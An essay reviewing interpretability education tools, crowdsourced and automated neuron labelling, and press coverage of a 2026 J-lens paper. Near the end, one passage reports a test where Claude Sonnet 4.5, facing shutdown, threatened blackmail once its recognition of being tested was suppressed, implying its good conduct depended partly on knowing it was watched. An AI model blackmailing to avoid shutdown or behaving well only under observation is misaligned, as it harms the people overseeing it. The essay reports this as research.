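By 9 February 2024 Lin had also spent his grants and was again funding the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a year of work on a platform for researchers. In the post announcing this change, Neuronpedia described the machine-written labels as "not currently amazing" and said that it was not an AI safety organisation, although Lin had introduced the original as "an AI safety game". A year later the site hosted more than 50 million explanations, about 5,000 times the number that Lin says players had submitted. Neuronpedia's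 *Introduction* now describes a research platform that covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models and offers free tools, including one that lets visitors steer a model.

### What makes a task suit volunteers

One LessWrong reader hoped Neuronpedia would become another Foldit, the game in which players fold proteins into stable shapes. Foldit and Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape, are probably the best-known examples of citizen science, in which members of the public do part of the research.

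Galaxy Zoo asks volunteers to classify photographs of galaxies, and most people can learn to tell a spiral galaxy from a smooth one in a few minutes. Volunteers pick from a short list of answers, so the project can show the same photograph to many people and let their mistakes cancel out. Neuronpedia asked players to write explanations in their own words, and answers like "words about pets" and "'cat' after a colour" can't be averaged. Votes could have served a similar purpose, but players had cast only about 500 by the time they had written 3,000 explanations.

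Foldit requires more skill and, like Neuronpedia, uses a computer to score players. But its score estimates the protein's energy, which has a basis in physics, and biologists can compare a promising shape with laboratory evidence. Explanations of neurons can't be checked against a known correct answer in this way. Galaxies also remain worth classifying for decades, whereas researchers had lost much of their interest in the neurons in Lin's puzzles within a year.

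Judging explanations might suit volunteers better than writing them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge explanations of neurons in image-recognition models. The workers looked at images and said whether each contained a particular thing, such as a lizard. The researchers then calculated how well the answers matched the neuron's activations. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), earlier human tests commonly used only the images that activated a neuron most. Those tests have the same blind spot as the cat example. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to estimate the match over all images.

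Workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when the thing they are looking for is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker who checks them all would correctly identify about nine of those and wrongly report lizards in about 129 others. The researchers therefore combined several workers' answers using a formula that accounted for the error rate and the rarity of lizards. They also used the neuron's activations and a cheap image model's guesses to concentrate on the images most likely to affect the result. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Volunteers could presumably do the same work, though they may enjoy it less than solving a puzzle.

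### What is left for human labellers

By October 2024, an automated system could outscore a skilled person at explaining neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at about $0.046 per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the system's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert, who was one of the researchers.

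The contest somewhat favoured the machine, which entered the best of 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three. The researchers had also trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the gap narrowed to 0.38 against 0.34. But at the expert's pace of 3.6 minutes per neuron, describing the whole model would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, accordingly treat labelling every feature by hand as infeasible.

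Most of the money now goes to checking the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to interpret 540 features, with $5 spent on writing the explanations and $45 on scoring them. Scoring cost about 8 cents per feature, a third of what Lin had paid for each score.

People still check the machine graders, usually on small samples. For *C²R* (2026), three people recruited at a university, with high-school-level English, did the same grading task on 30 features and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of individual predictions. The resulting scores matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.74. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers judged explanations of 40 features and agreed with the automatic pass-or-fail verdict on 38 and 37 of them.

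*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. A language model and a panel of three psychologists separately reviewed 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The model found three-quarters of the features the psychologists accepted, but they rejected nearly two-thirds of its choices. This seems the more relevant test for a researcher trying to pick a few good features out of a large pool.

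Human labels can also be too vague to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels, with an average length of about three words. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns", which may be true of all of them but doesn't show how they differ.

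Researchers who bring people back into the process mostly want specialists. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object that language models now both write and grade explanations, so the models' errors can go unnoticed. Their system, which is for people who already know how sparse autoencoders go wrong, compares several models' explanations and several scores, then directs a person to features that need inspection. It also learns from the person's decisions and applies them to similar features, which let three experts work through a set of 16,384.

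In 2026 Neuronpedia still asks for outside help, but with benchmarks, code and training new models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, say that these jobs don't necessarily need much experience, though most would need some programming. Their article presents a tool, developed with Anthropic, that translates activations directly into English and can sometimes label features too. The tool can also make things up, so somebody still has to check its output.

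Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator trained for the task can learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and so give high scores to descriptions that people can't use. They propose showing people a description, asking them to predict the activations, and training the simulator on their answers. Someone who had never heard of a sparse autoencoder could make these predictions, and might even be a better choice than an expert if the descriptions were for the public.

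## Interactive tools that teach how a model produces text

A Neuronpedia player could explain a neuron well without knowing how GPT-2 turned a prompt into a sentence. Other researchers have built browser tools that teach this process by letting people watch text pass through a real model. Some of these researchers have also tested what people understood afterwards.

### Large models, live models and the learner's own text

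An ideal tool for beginners would use a model large enough to resemble familiar chatbots, run it in real time, and accept any text the learner types, but these aims conflict. A model that runs in a web browser has to be small because the learner's computer must download and run it. Developers can avoid this limit by running a larger model in advance and storing the results, but then learners can choose only from prompts the developers prepared.

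*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) runs a small language model live in the browser. A transformer is the stack of layers, with attention, that most language models use. The model is GPT-2 small, also used in the Neuronpedia game, and the browser downloads it on the first visit. The learner types a prompt, and coloured bands show its tokens moving from left to right through the model. The page displays one layer at a time to keep the picture simple, and learners can click on a component to see its arithmetic.

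Learners can also change how the model picks its next token. Chatbots don't always take the likeliest token. They often draw at random from the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A low temperature (*T*) widens the gaps between scores, and a high one narrows them. In one of the tool's examples, "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature. At a high temperature it has 22%, and the fifth-placed token, "easily", has almost 19%. With the slider, users can see that temperature, often described as a creativity control, only reshapes the probabilities.

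Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization is a three-dimensional drawing of every matrix multiplication in a tiny model, a nano-GPT. Learners can zoom in on any multiplication, but they can't change the prompt. Cho and colleagues think that so much mathematics at once may overwhelm beginners.

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) replays stored model output instead of running a model live. Kasner and Dušek ran several openly available models on prompts they had chosen and saved the tokens and probabilities, which the page shows as an animation that learners can pause or step through. The models are GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Aya Expanse, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. Lincroft and colleagues describe them as "frontier-scale", which seems generous because none of the leading commercial models is included. The page works in five languages, including Czech and Ukrainian, and one view animates training, in which the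 model's guess is compared with the real next token. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high-school students at outreach events and report generally positive feedback, but no measurements of learning.

Google's Patchscopes explorable, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), also relies on prepared examples, but it shows readers what happens when researchers alter a model's internal state. It presents a way to make a model describe one of its own activations in words. The researchers run a 40-layer model on "Diana, Princess of Wales", copy the activation at "Wales" and paste it into a second prompt. This prompt is a list of names with descriptions (such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor") that ends with a placeholder, "x". The model continues the list and so describes whatever the pasted activation represents.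 By copying from one layer after another, the researchers found that the model usually identifies who or what a name refers to within its first 20 layers. Readers can switch between examples and layers but can't enter a name of their own.

PatchLens achieves all three aims by running the model on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service. The browser sends the learner's prompt to the service and displays the result. The drawback is that the tool depends on this service, which other projects may not be able to rely on.

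| Tool | Model | Live | Learner's own text | Learner can alter activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM Visualization | A nano-GPT | Yes | No | No |
| AnimatedLLM | Five open models or model families | No | No | No |
| Patchscopes explorable | A 40-layer model | Apparently not | No | Prepared examples only |
| PatchLens | GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | Yes | Yes, one at a time |

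### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

More than 490,000 people in over 200 countries have used Transformer Explainer. To measure understanding, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to know how generative AI works but rated their familiarity with it as low. They randomly assigned each person to Transformer Explainer, a widely read blog post, or a popular series of video lessons. Participants had up to 45 minutes with the material, then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. The analysis included 90 people.

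Users of the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison). They did relatively poorly on the one component without its own interactive elements. They outscored the blog readers most clearly on how the model selects its next token, which they could explore with sliders. This pattern is some evidence that the interaction itself helped.

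Several choices in the study made a favourable result more likely or harder to interpret. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for their own tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double each *p*-value, to about 0.04. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing attention checks, rushing the quiz or barely using the material. Excluding people after random assignment can make groups less alike, for instance if boredom made more people careless with the blog than with the tool. Three instructors chose the learning objectives and helped review the questions, and two of them also co-wrote the paper. There was no pre-test, and participants took the quiz straight after the lesson, so the study didn't measure what they remembered later.

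The video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored about as low as the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding. Interactive tools may carry the same risk. An earlier paper, *exploRNN* (2020), compared people who learned about recurrent neural networks from an interactive tool with people who learned from a text. The text readers recalled terms better, and the researchers raised the possibility that learning in small, affirming steps had given the tool's users an "illusion of knowing".

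### Did interactive pages fail on language models?

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave each of 605 US adults one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how datasets shape what AI systems do. Within each topic, some used an interactive page from Google, some read the same content as a PDF, and some had no tutorial. Everyone answered questions about a realistic AI problem before and after.

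Average scores on fairness, diversity and datasets rose among people who used the interactive pages. The average for diversity went from 0.69 to 0.81 out of 1. Scores on language models fell somewhat in all three groups. The interactive page for that topic let people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put there, and watch the candidates change as they edited the rest of the sentence. Its users' average rating of their own AI literacy still rose, from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5.

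Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than a topic like fairness because they are probabilistic and less intuitive, so learners may need more guidance. This can't explain why scores also fell among people who had no tutorial to misunderstand. A more likely cause is that the later questions on this topic were harder than the earlier ones.

The same doubt applies to the gains, because people with no tutorial improved almost as much on datasets (from 0.46 to 0.58) as people who used the interactive page (from 0.53 to 0.67). After adjusting for earlier scores, the researchers found no significant overall advantage for the interactive pages over the PDFs or no tutorial. People who used interactive pages did do better than those with no tutorial on questions about topics they hadn't studied, but not significantly better than those who used the PDFs. The study is therefore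 weak evidence that interactive pages fail to teach people about language models, and its evidence that they work for other topics is not much stronger.

### Reading and swapping activations in PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues argue that existing tools teach people what a model consists of but not how it arrives at a particular word. PatchLens instead lets learners use two research methods, the logit lens and activation patching, to find out why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

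A model normally converts activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. For layer 20, it computes softmax(*Wh*₂₀), using that layer's activation *h*₂₀ in place of the final layer's. PatchLens does this for every layer and position and shows the results in a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the top-ranked token, with darker shading for a higher probability. Early layers often produce irrelevant-looking tokens, and later ones tend to converge on the answer.

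Clicking on a cell opens a ranked list of tokens. At layer 40 in the row for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", the top ten tokens include "Rome", although no city has appeared in the prompt by that point. The readout only approximates what the activation contains, and later layers could overwrite "Rome" or ignore it, so the list doesn't establish that the model has already found its answer and is carrying it forward. The model may also use information that never ranks near the top of any list.

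Activation patching, the method that changed "Rome" to "Paris" in the earlier example, tests whether the model uses what an activation contains. In PatchLens, the learner runs the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts separately, which produces two grids. In the Eiffel Tower grid, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third in the cell for "Tower" at layer 20. The learner drags this cell onto the cell for "um" at the same layer in the Colosseum grid. "Tower" and "um" each end a landmark's name. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the copied activation in place.

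Most of the grid stays the same in this third run, because the swap can affect only later layers, at "um" and the tokens after it. PatchLens colours the changed cells purple, so a learner can trace them to the end of the row for "of", where "Paris" has replaced "Rome".

If the answer had stayed the same, the information that mattered was probably somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts before drawing general conclusions about a model. PatchLens allows only one swap at a time, which is easier to follow but shows the learner only a single case.

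### Five design problems

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop at a summer school for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, and most of those who finished the tutorial found something that looked interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a firm conclusion from this. The team identified five problems from the workshop, earlier research and the methods themselves.

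People can't read a model's activations directly. The logit lens turns them into words, but researchers usually plot the results as a heatmap. Ten of the 13 students were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps. They struggled to connect the plot with the model. PatchLens shows the words in a grid, with arrows that trace the path from layer to layer, and learners make their swaps in the same grid.

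Learners have to design an experiment as well as run the method. The logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word. A prompt that ends with a complete sentence tends to produce punctuation, and a stray space at the end can change the result. The students asked questions easily but struggled to turn them into experiments. PatchLens therefore has guided activities that begin with a worked example and gradually leave more to the learner. Hints appear only on request, first suggesting where to look and eventually loading a working experiment.

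A beginner may think the tool is broken when a swap leaves the answer unchanged, though a researcher would learn something from that result about where to look next. The team checked every prompt in the guided activities beforehand so that people's first experiments would work. Learners can still enter their own prompts at any stage.

**Results don't make their own limits clear.** An expert who sees "Rome" in a cell knows that the model may not be using it, but a beginner doesn't. Some students also left the workshop less sure of what they knew, including one with a computer science background who wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". PatchLens explains in plain language, next to each display, what that display can and can't establish.

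The workshop's model didn't behave like a familiar chatbot. Seeing a prediction after every token of the prompt confused the students, and several doubted that the method applied to their own questions because the model wasn't a chat assistant. PatchLens offers larger models, including chat versions, and opens with slides about the differences. These models still differ from commercial chatbots, which can also have memory, search tools and hidden instructions.

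Ten philosophy students from a later year tried the first complete version. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The team then added a walkthrough and fixed a fault with stray spaces that had made two students lose confidence in the tool. Two students found the interface crowded, but the team kept the dense grid so that learners could see the prediction develop across the layers.

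### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults online who had no formal AI background but were at least moderately interested in how AI language tools work. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. Of the 61 people whose results they analysed, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. After using the tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics that either tool could teach, such as whether a chatbot without search looks up its answers or generates them.

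| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 59.1 | Below 68 |

Guessing would produce about 3.25 correct answers, so both groups did much better than chance. PatchLens users averaged 1.22 fewer correct answers than Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. Because it includes zero, the study doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer teaches more.

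The result also doesn't establish that the tools teach equally well. To establish that, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter (one question, perhaps) and then find that the whole interval fell within that margin. This interval extends to almost three questions in Transformer Explainer's favour. It does make a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question unlikely.

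The study was too small to support further conclusions. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would miss a true difference of 1.22 questions about two times in three, and it would take around 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Nobody took the test before using a tool. Random assignment still lets the researchers compare the groups with each other, but they can't say how much, if anything, either group learned. A pre-test would also have let them adjust for what each person already knew, which would probably have narrowed the interval.

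Random assignment can leave small groups unequal by chance. The Transformer Explainer group was initially more interested in learning about AI, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and interested people may learn more from any tool. The PatchLens group had seen more media coverage of AI and used AI slightly more often. Lincroft and colleagues list these imbalances as a possible explanation for the gap in scores. But when they adjusted for two of them, the gap grew slightly, to 1.28 questions.

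The exclusions made more difference. The team removed six people who had finished the study, four of them from the PatchLens group. Three of those four had changed their answers about their AI background until they passed the entry questions. Removing them was reasonable, but they may well have known more about AI than they admitted. With all six back in the analysis, the gap shrinks to 0.54 questions.

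### Confidence, prompts and effort

PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). The difference in ratings could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that PatchLens makes people overconfident. When the researchers converted the ratings into percentages, PatchLens users' ratings were about 5 points above their scores and Transformer Explainer users' ratings were about 10 points below theirs, but the conversion is arbitrary. Fifteen people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, which suggests that they didn't judge each topic separately. Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Even so, self-ratings alone would have put PatchLens slightly ahead, just as they put the videos level with Transformer Explainer in the study by Cho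 and colleagues.

The two groups differed most clearly in what they typed. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Of the 27 prompts that the Transformer Explainer group ran, 26 only added words to the tool's default sentence. PatchLens users often kept the form of a question from the tutorial but changed its content. The tutorial used "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that the model's only input is the prompt, and one person rewrote it to be about pets.

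Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. That is plausible, but the comparison favored PatchLens. It displays nothing until the learner runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial includes a suggestion to try one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen. Some of the 21 people were probably following the tutorial. Getting learners to experiment this way would still be useful to a teacher, but it is weaker evidence of curiosity.

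PatchLens users also reported less mental demand. If one person were picked at random from each group, the PatchLens user would give the lower rating 38 percentage points more often than the higher one, and the confidence interval excludes zero. The groups didn't clearly differ on usability, engagement or how easily they could follow the explanations. Lower demand is welcome if people learn as much, but it could also mean that PatchLens users had less to learn, since the tutorial leaves out most of the technical vocabulary that Transformer Explainer introduces.

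### Was the test at fault?

Lincroft and colleagues read their inconclusive result as "evidence about what such an instrument measures". They argue that a test uses the vocabulary of the lessons it accompanies, so it can't distinguish a learner who missed an idea from one who learned it in other words. They cite a question that asked what changes inside a model when a user includes three labelled film reviews in a prompt. Three of the four answers, including the correct one, referred to the model's "weights", a word the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. A PatchLens user could have understood that examples in a prompt don't retrain the model and still have picked the wrong answer.

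But that question accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. Without it, PatchLens users were still 0.91 questions behind, again with a confidence interval that includes zero. They also did worse on the question of whether a correct answer had been generated or looked up, which is worded fairly plainly. The researchers add that the gap is smaller than the typical measurement error in one person's score, which is 1.53 questions. But individual errors largely cancel out in a group average, and the confidence interval already allows for what remains.

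A stronger defence of PatchLens is that the test left out what makes it different, the logit lens and activation patching. To be fair to both groups, the test covered only what either tool could teach. PatchLens users may have learned that a model can contain information without using it, but the test didn't measure this. Researchers could easily check by describing a new swap, asking learners what the result would and wouldn't establish, and comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't used the tool.

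The team also argues that users find the subject easier in PatchLens than in Transformer Explainer, but the interface harder. When asked what had confused them or needed improving, 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with about 10% of PatchLens users. About a third of PatchLens users reported trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. One PatchLens user said of the drag-and-drop step, "I don't think I got it to work". These figures come from short written comments, and the two researchers who sorted them often disagreed at first and settled the categories by discussion.

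A further 38% of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the rows, layers or cells meant, compared with 24% who had similar trouble with Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues treat this as a problem with the display, but a person who doesn't know what a cell in the grid stands for doesn't know what an activation is, which is part of the subject. They also suggest that scores on language models may have fallen in the study by Zhao and colleagues because of how the page represented the model, but this again can't explain why people who never saw the page did worse too.

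Lincroft and colleagues propose using the two tools in sequence because the complaints about them were nearly opposite. Learners would first see how a model is put together in Transformer Explainer, then make swaps inside one in PatchLens. A study of this sequence could show whether the vocabulary from Transformer Explainer makes PatchLens's grid easier to read. It would also need to track how people later use their usual chatbot, where they can't see any of what they have just studied. The team cites conflicting evidence on whether such lessons carry over. In one study, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers. In another, people given a short explanation of how a model works accepted its wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored more of its correct ones.

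## Putting findings about model internals into plain words

Most people who hear about interpretability will never open a tool like PatchLens. They will read a sentence about a finding, written by a journalist, a company or another language model. Before that, someone has to measure something inside a model, turn the measurements into a picture and name the parts of the picture. Each step can lose information or add an unsupported interpretation, and a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell whether this has happened.

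### From a heatmap to a paragraph

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that automates all of these steps. ELIA analyses how OLMo-2, an openly available language model, responds to a prompt such as "The capital of France is". It sends the resulting charts and a summary of the data to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can process images as well as text, and Qwen writes an explanation for the reader.

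ELIA's attribution analysis scores how strongly each token in the prompt influenced each token in the answer. One way to do this is to remove a token and measure how much the output changes. ELIA displays the scores as a heatmap, a grid in which brighter cells mean stronger influence. A bright cell shows that a token mattered but not why, so any reason given in the written explanation must come from a source other than the heatmap.

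The function vector analysis compares the model's activation with the average activations for 120 kinds of task, such as detecting spam or naming a capital. It plots them on a three-dimensional chart, which discards most of the information in each activation. The France prompt scored highly on "country capitals", but it is also one of the five example prompts for that category, so it was compared with an average that included it.

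For circuit tracing, a small second network approximates OLMo's activations with 512 features per layer, and ELIA draws a graph of how these features influence one another. Qwen names each feature based on the tokens that activate it most. Eidt and Feldhus describe the France graph as a "systematic buildup from basic grammar to sophisticated geographical knowledge". But judging by the feature names, some of the geography comes before the grammar in an appendix example that also leads to "Paris", where "country capitals" is active in layer 4, "article usage" in layer 7 and "article structures" in layer 21.

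### What "verified" means

ELIA also checks Qwen's explanations. Qwen splits its own text into separate claims, and a program compares the numerical ones with the data. For claims about meaning, ELIA prompts Qwen itself to judge whether they are plausible given the data. The checker verified 628 of 667 claims, or 94%.

| Explanation | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
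| Attribution: integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Attribution: occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Function vectors: position on the chart | 23 of 24 | 95.8% |
| Function vectors: broad task type | 47 of 47 | 100% |
| Function vectors: specific category | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| Function vectors: change across layers | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Circuits: overview | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| Circuits: subnetworks | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
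| Circuits: single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

These rates are less reassuring because the checker could pass claims that its scores did not fully support. In one explanation, Qwen wrote that the token "of" had connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The checker marked this as verified because the token's average influence was 0.15, above the threshold of 0.08. That score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it connected the two words or ensured the answer.

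Qwen also wrote that high activations suggested strong confidence in the answer. The checker accepted this on the general principle that late layers bring information together. It could have looked up the probability the model gave to "Paris", which would have been a much better test of confidence. A similar principle, that early layers handle grammar and later ones meaning, probably explains why the story about the France graph is so tidy.

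Checking the names of features is circular too. One claim about "country-related terms" passed because it matched the label "Identifying country-related terms", which Qwen had written itself. Eidt and Feldhus acknowledge the risk of using one model for both jobs. They constrain its judgements with fixed rules, rely on the program where possible, and use settings that make Qwen return the same verdict each time. The program guards against invented numbers, but a verdict that Qwen repeats can still be wrong. A different model, or people checking a sample of claims, would be a more independent test.

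The researchers tested the graphs by switching off the features and paths that ELIA had identified. This changed the output far more than switching off random ones, which is good evidence that the graphs contain parts that matter to the output. It doesn't show that Qwen's names for those parts are correct.

### Eighteen students

Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science undergraduates to use ELIA for about an hour and answer three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Language-model novices averaged 95%, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). The researchers conclude that the explanations "helped bridge the knowledge gap for non-experts".

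The study can't support that conclusion. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, so the test couldn't show who understood more. Novices missed an average of about half a question out of nine, and harder questions might have separated the groups. The researchers also didn't test anyone beforehand or give a comparison group the charts without Qwen's text, so they don't know whether there was a gap to begin with or whether the explanations helped close it.

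With only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be between about −0.2 and 0.7, so experience could have mattered a lot. Computer science students also don't represent the policymakers ELIA is partly meant to help very well, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

The study provides more evidence about what people like. The students gave the three-dimensional chart the highest possible median rating for clarity and found the heatmap confusing. But a chart can look clear because it leaves a lot out, and the ratings don't show what the students thought the distances on the three-dimensional chart meant.

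### The God feature

An early attempt by a person to put such findings into plain words was Scott Alexander's 2023 post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "Monosemantic" means having a single meaning. The post is about an Anthropic paper that applied a sparse autoencoder to a tiny language model with 512 neurons. His main example is feature 2663, which he says represents God.

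Alexander describes a feature labelled "God" in enough detail for readers with no training to see that the label doesn't quite fit. The text that activated the feature most strongly was a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus about God sending snow. When the feature is active, the model is more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla", and "-zilla" doesn't match the label. Alexander also quotes a machine-written description of the neuron that contributes most to the feature. The description mentions accented Latin characters and HTML tags but not God, and he calls it "reading tea leaves".

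His central image is a bigger AI inside every AI, trying to get out. It memorably explains how superposition would pack extra concepts into a network, but it could make people imagine a second agent trapped inside the first. It also implies that the bigger AI has a definite size for researchers to discover, although they chose the number of features themselves, from about 2,000 to about 100,000 in the experiments he describes. When the autoencoder had few features, a single one covered the word "the" in mathematical writing, but with 16,384 it had separate ones for machine learning, complex analysis and topology.

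Alexander warns at the start that he might "just barely, sort of understand this", and his line about having seen the AI's soul is obviously a joke, but people have to read the essay to see the warning and recognize the joke.

### One finding, three versions

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published a technical paper, a summary for general readers, interactive figures and outside commentaries on a single set of findings. This makes it possible to follow a claim from one version to the next. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before converting an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities, the J-lens multiplies it by a matrix, *J*, so the calculation for layer ℓ (again leaving out a rescaling step) is

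softmax(*WJ*ₗ*h*ₗ)

The matrix estimates how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the model's final activations at that token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. The researchers call the patterns linked to these words the J-space.

Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered "8" without mentioning spiders. The J-lens showed "spider" partway through the model's layers. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the one linked to "ant", Claude answered "6", so the "spider" pattern had helped produce the original answer. The researchers compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised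 systems at once.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space to see what the model could do without it. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), stated their result more strongly, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* badly misreported it.

| Version | What the J-space is needed for |
|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | The model is still fluent without it, but "struggles" with more complex internal reasoning |
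| Anthropic's summary | Without it, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" |
| The Indian Express | It makes Claude "smarter", but Claude may not rely on it "for most reasoning tasks" |

"Higher-order cognitive functions" is a grand term for these tasks. According to Anthropic, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, and performance on summarising and writing rhymes fell below the level of a much smaller model. According to the summary, the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar. The newspaper reported that it isn't involved in most "reasoning tasks", which is nearly the opposite of the finding. The newspaper did include Anthropic's denial that it had proved Claude conscious, a caveat one might have expected it to omit.

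News coverage also changed smaller details. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reported that Claude had attributed the passage itself to Hugo.

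The interactive figures let readers examine the evidence more closely. The paper's display shows the top-ranked word at each layer and position, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. In one figure, Claude is given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" rank highly while it counts. The Decoder's caption describes the model as "engaging in introspection" but doesn't mention that the prompt asked for it.

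### Which part became news

The most important finding for AI safety came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

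Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the story about consciousness drowned out this result. Some of the headlines support that. Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026), Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* all have headlines about Claude's inner life rather than safety tests. Huxiu also accuses Anthropic of playing down the risk to suit its business. That seems unfair, since the company's summary describes the blackmail result at length and calls it concerning. Huxiu's own summary omits that the threats occurred only some of the time, a detail The Decoder included.

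### Critics and replies

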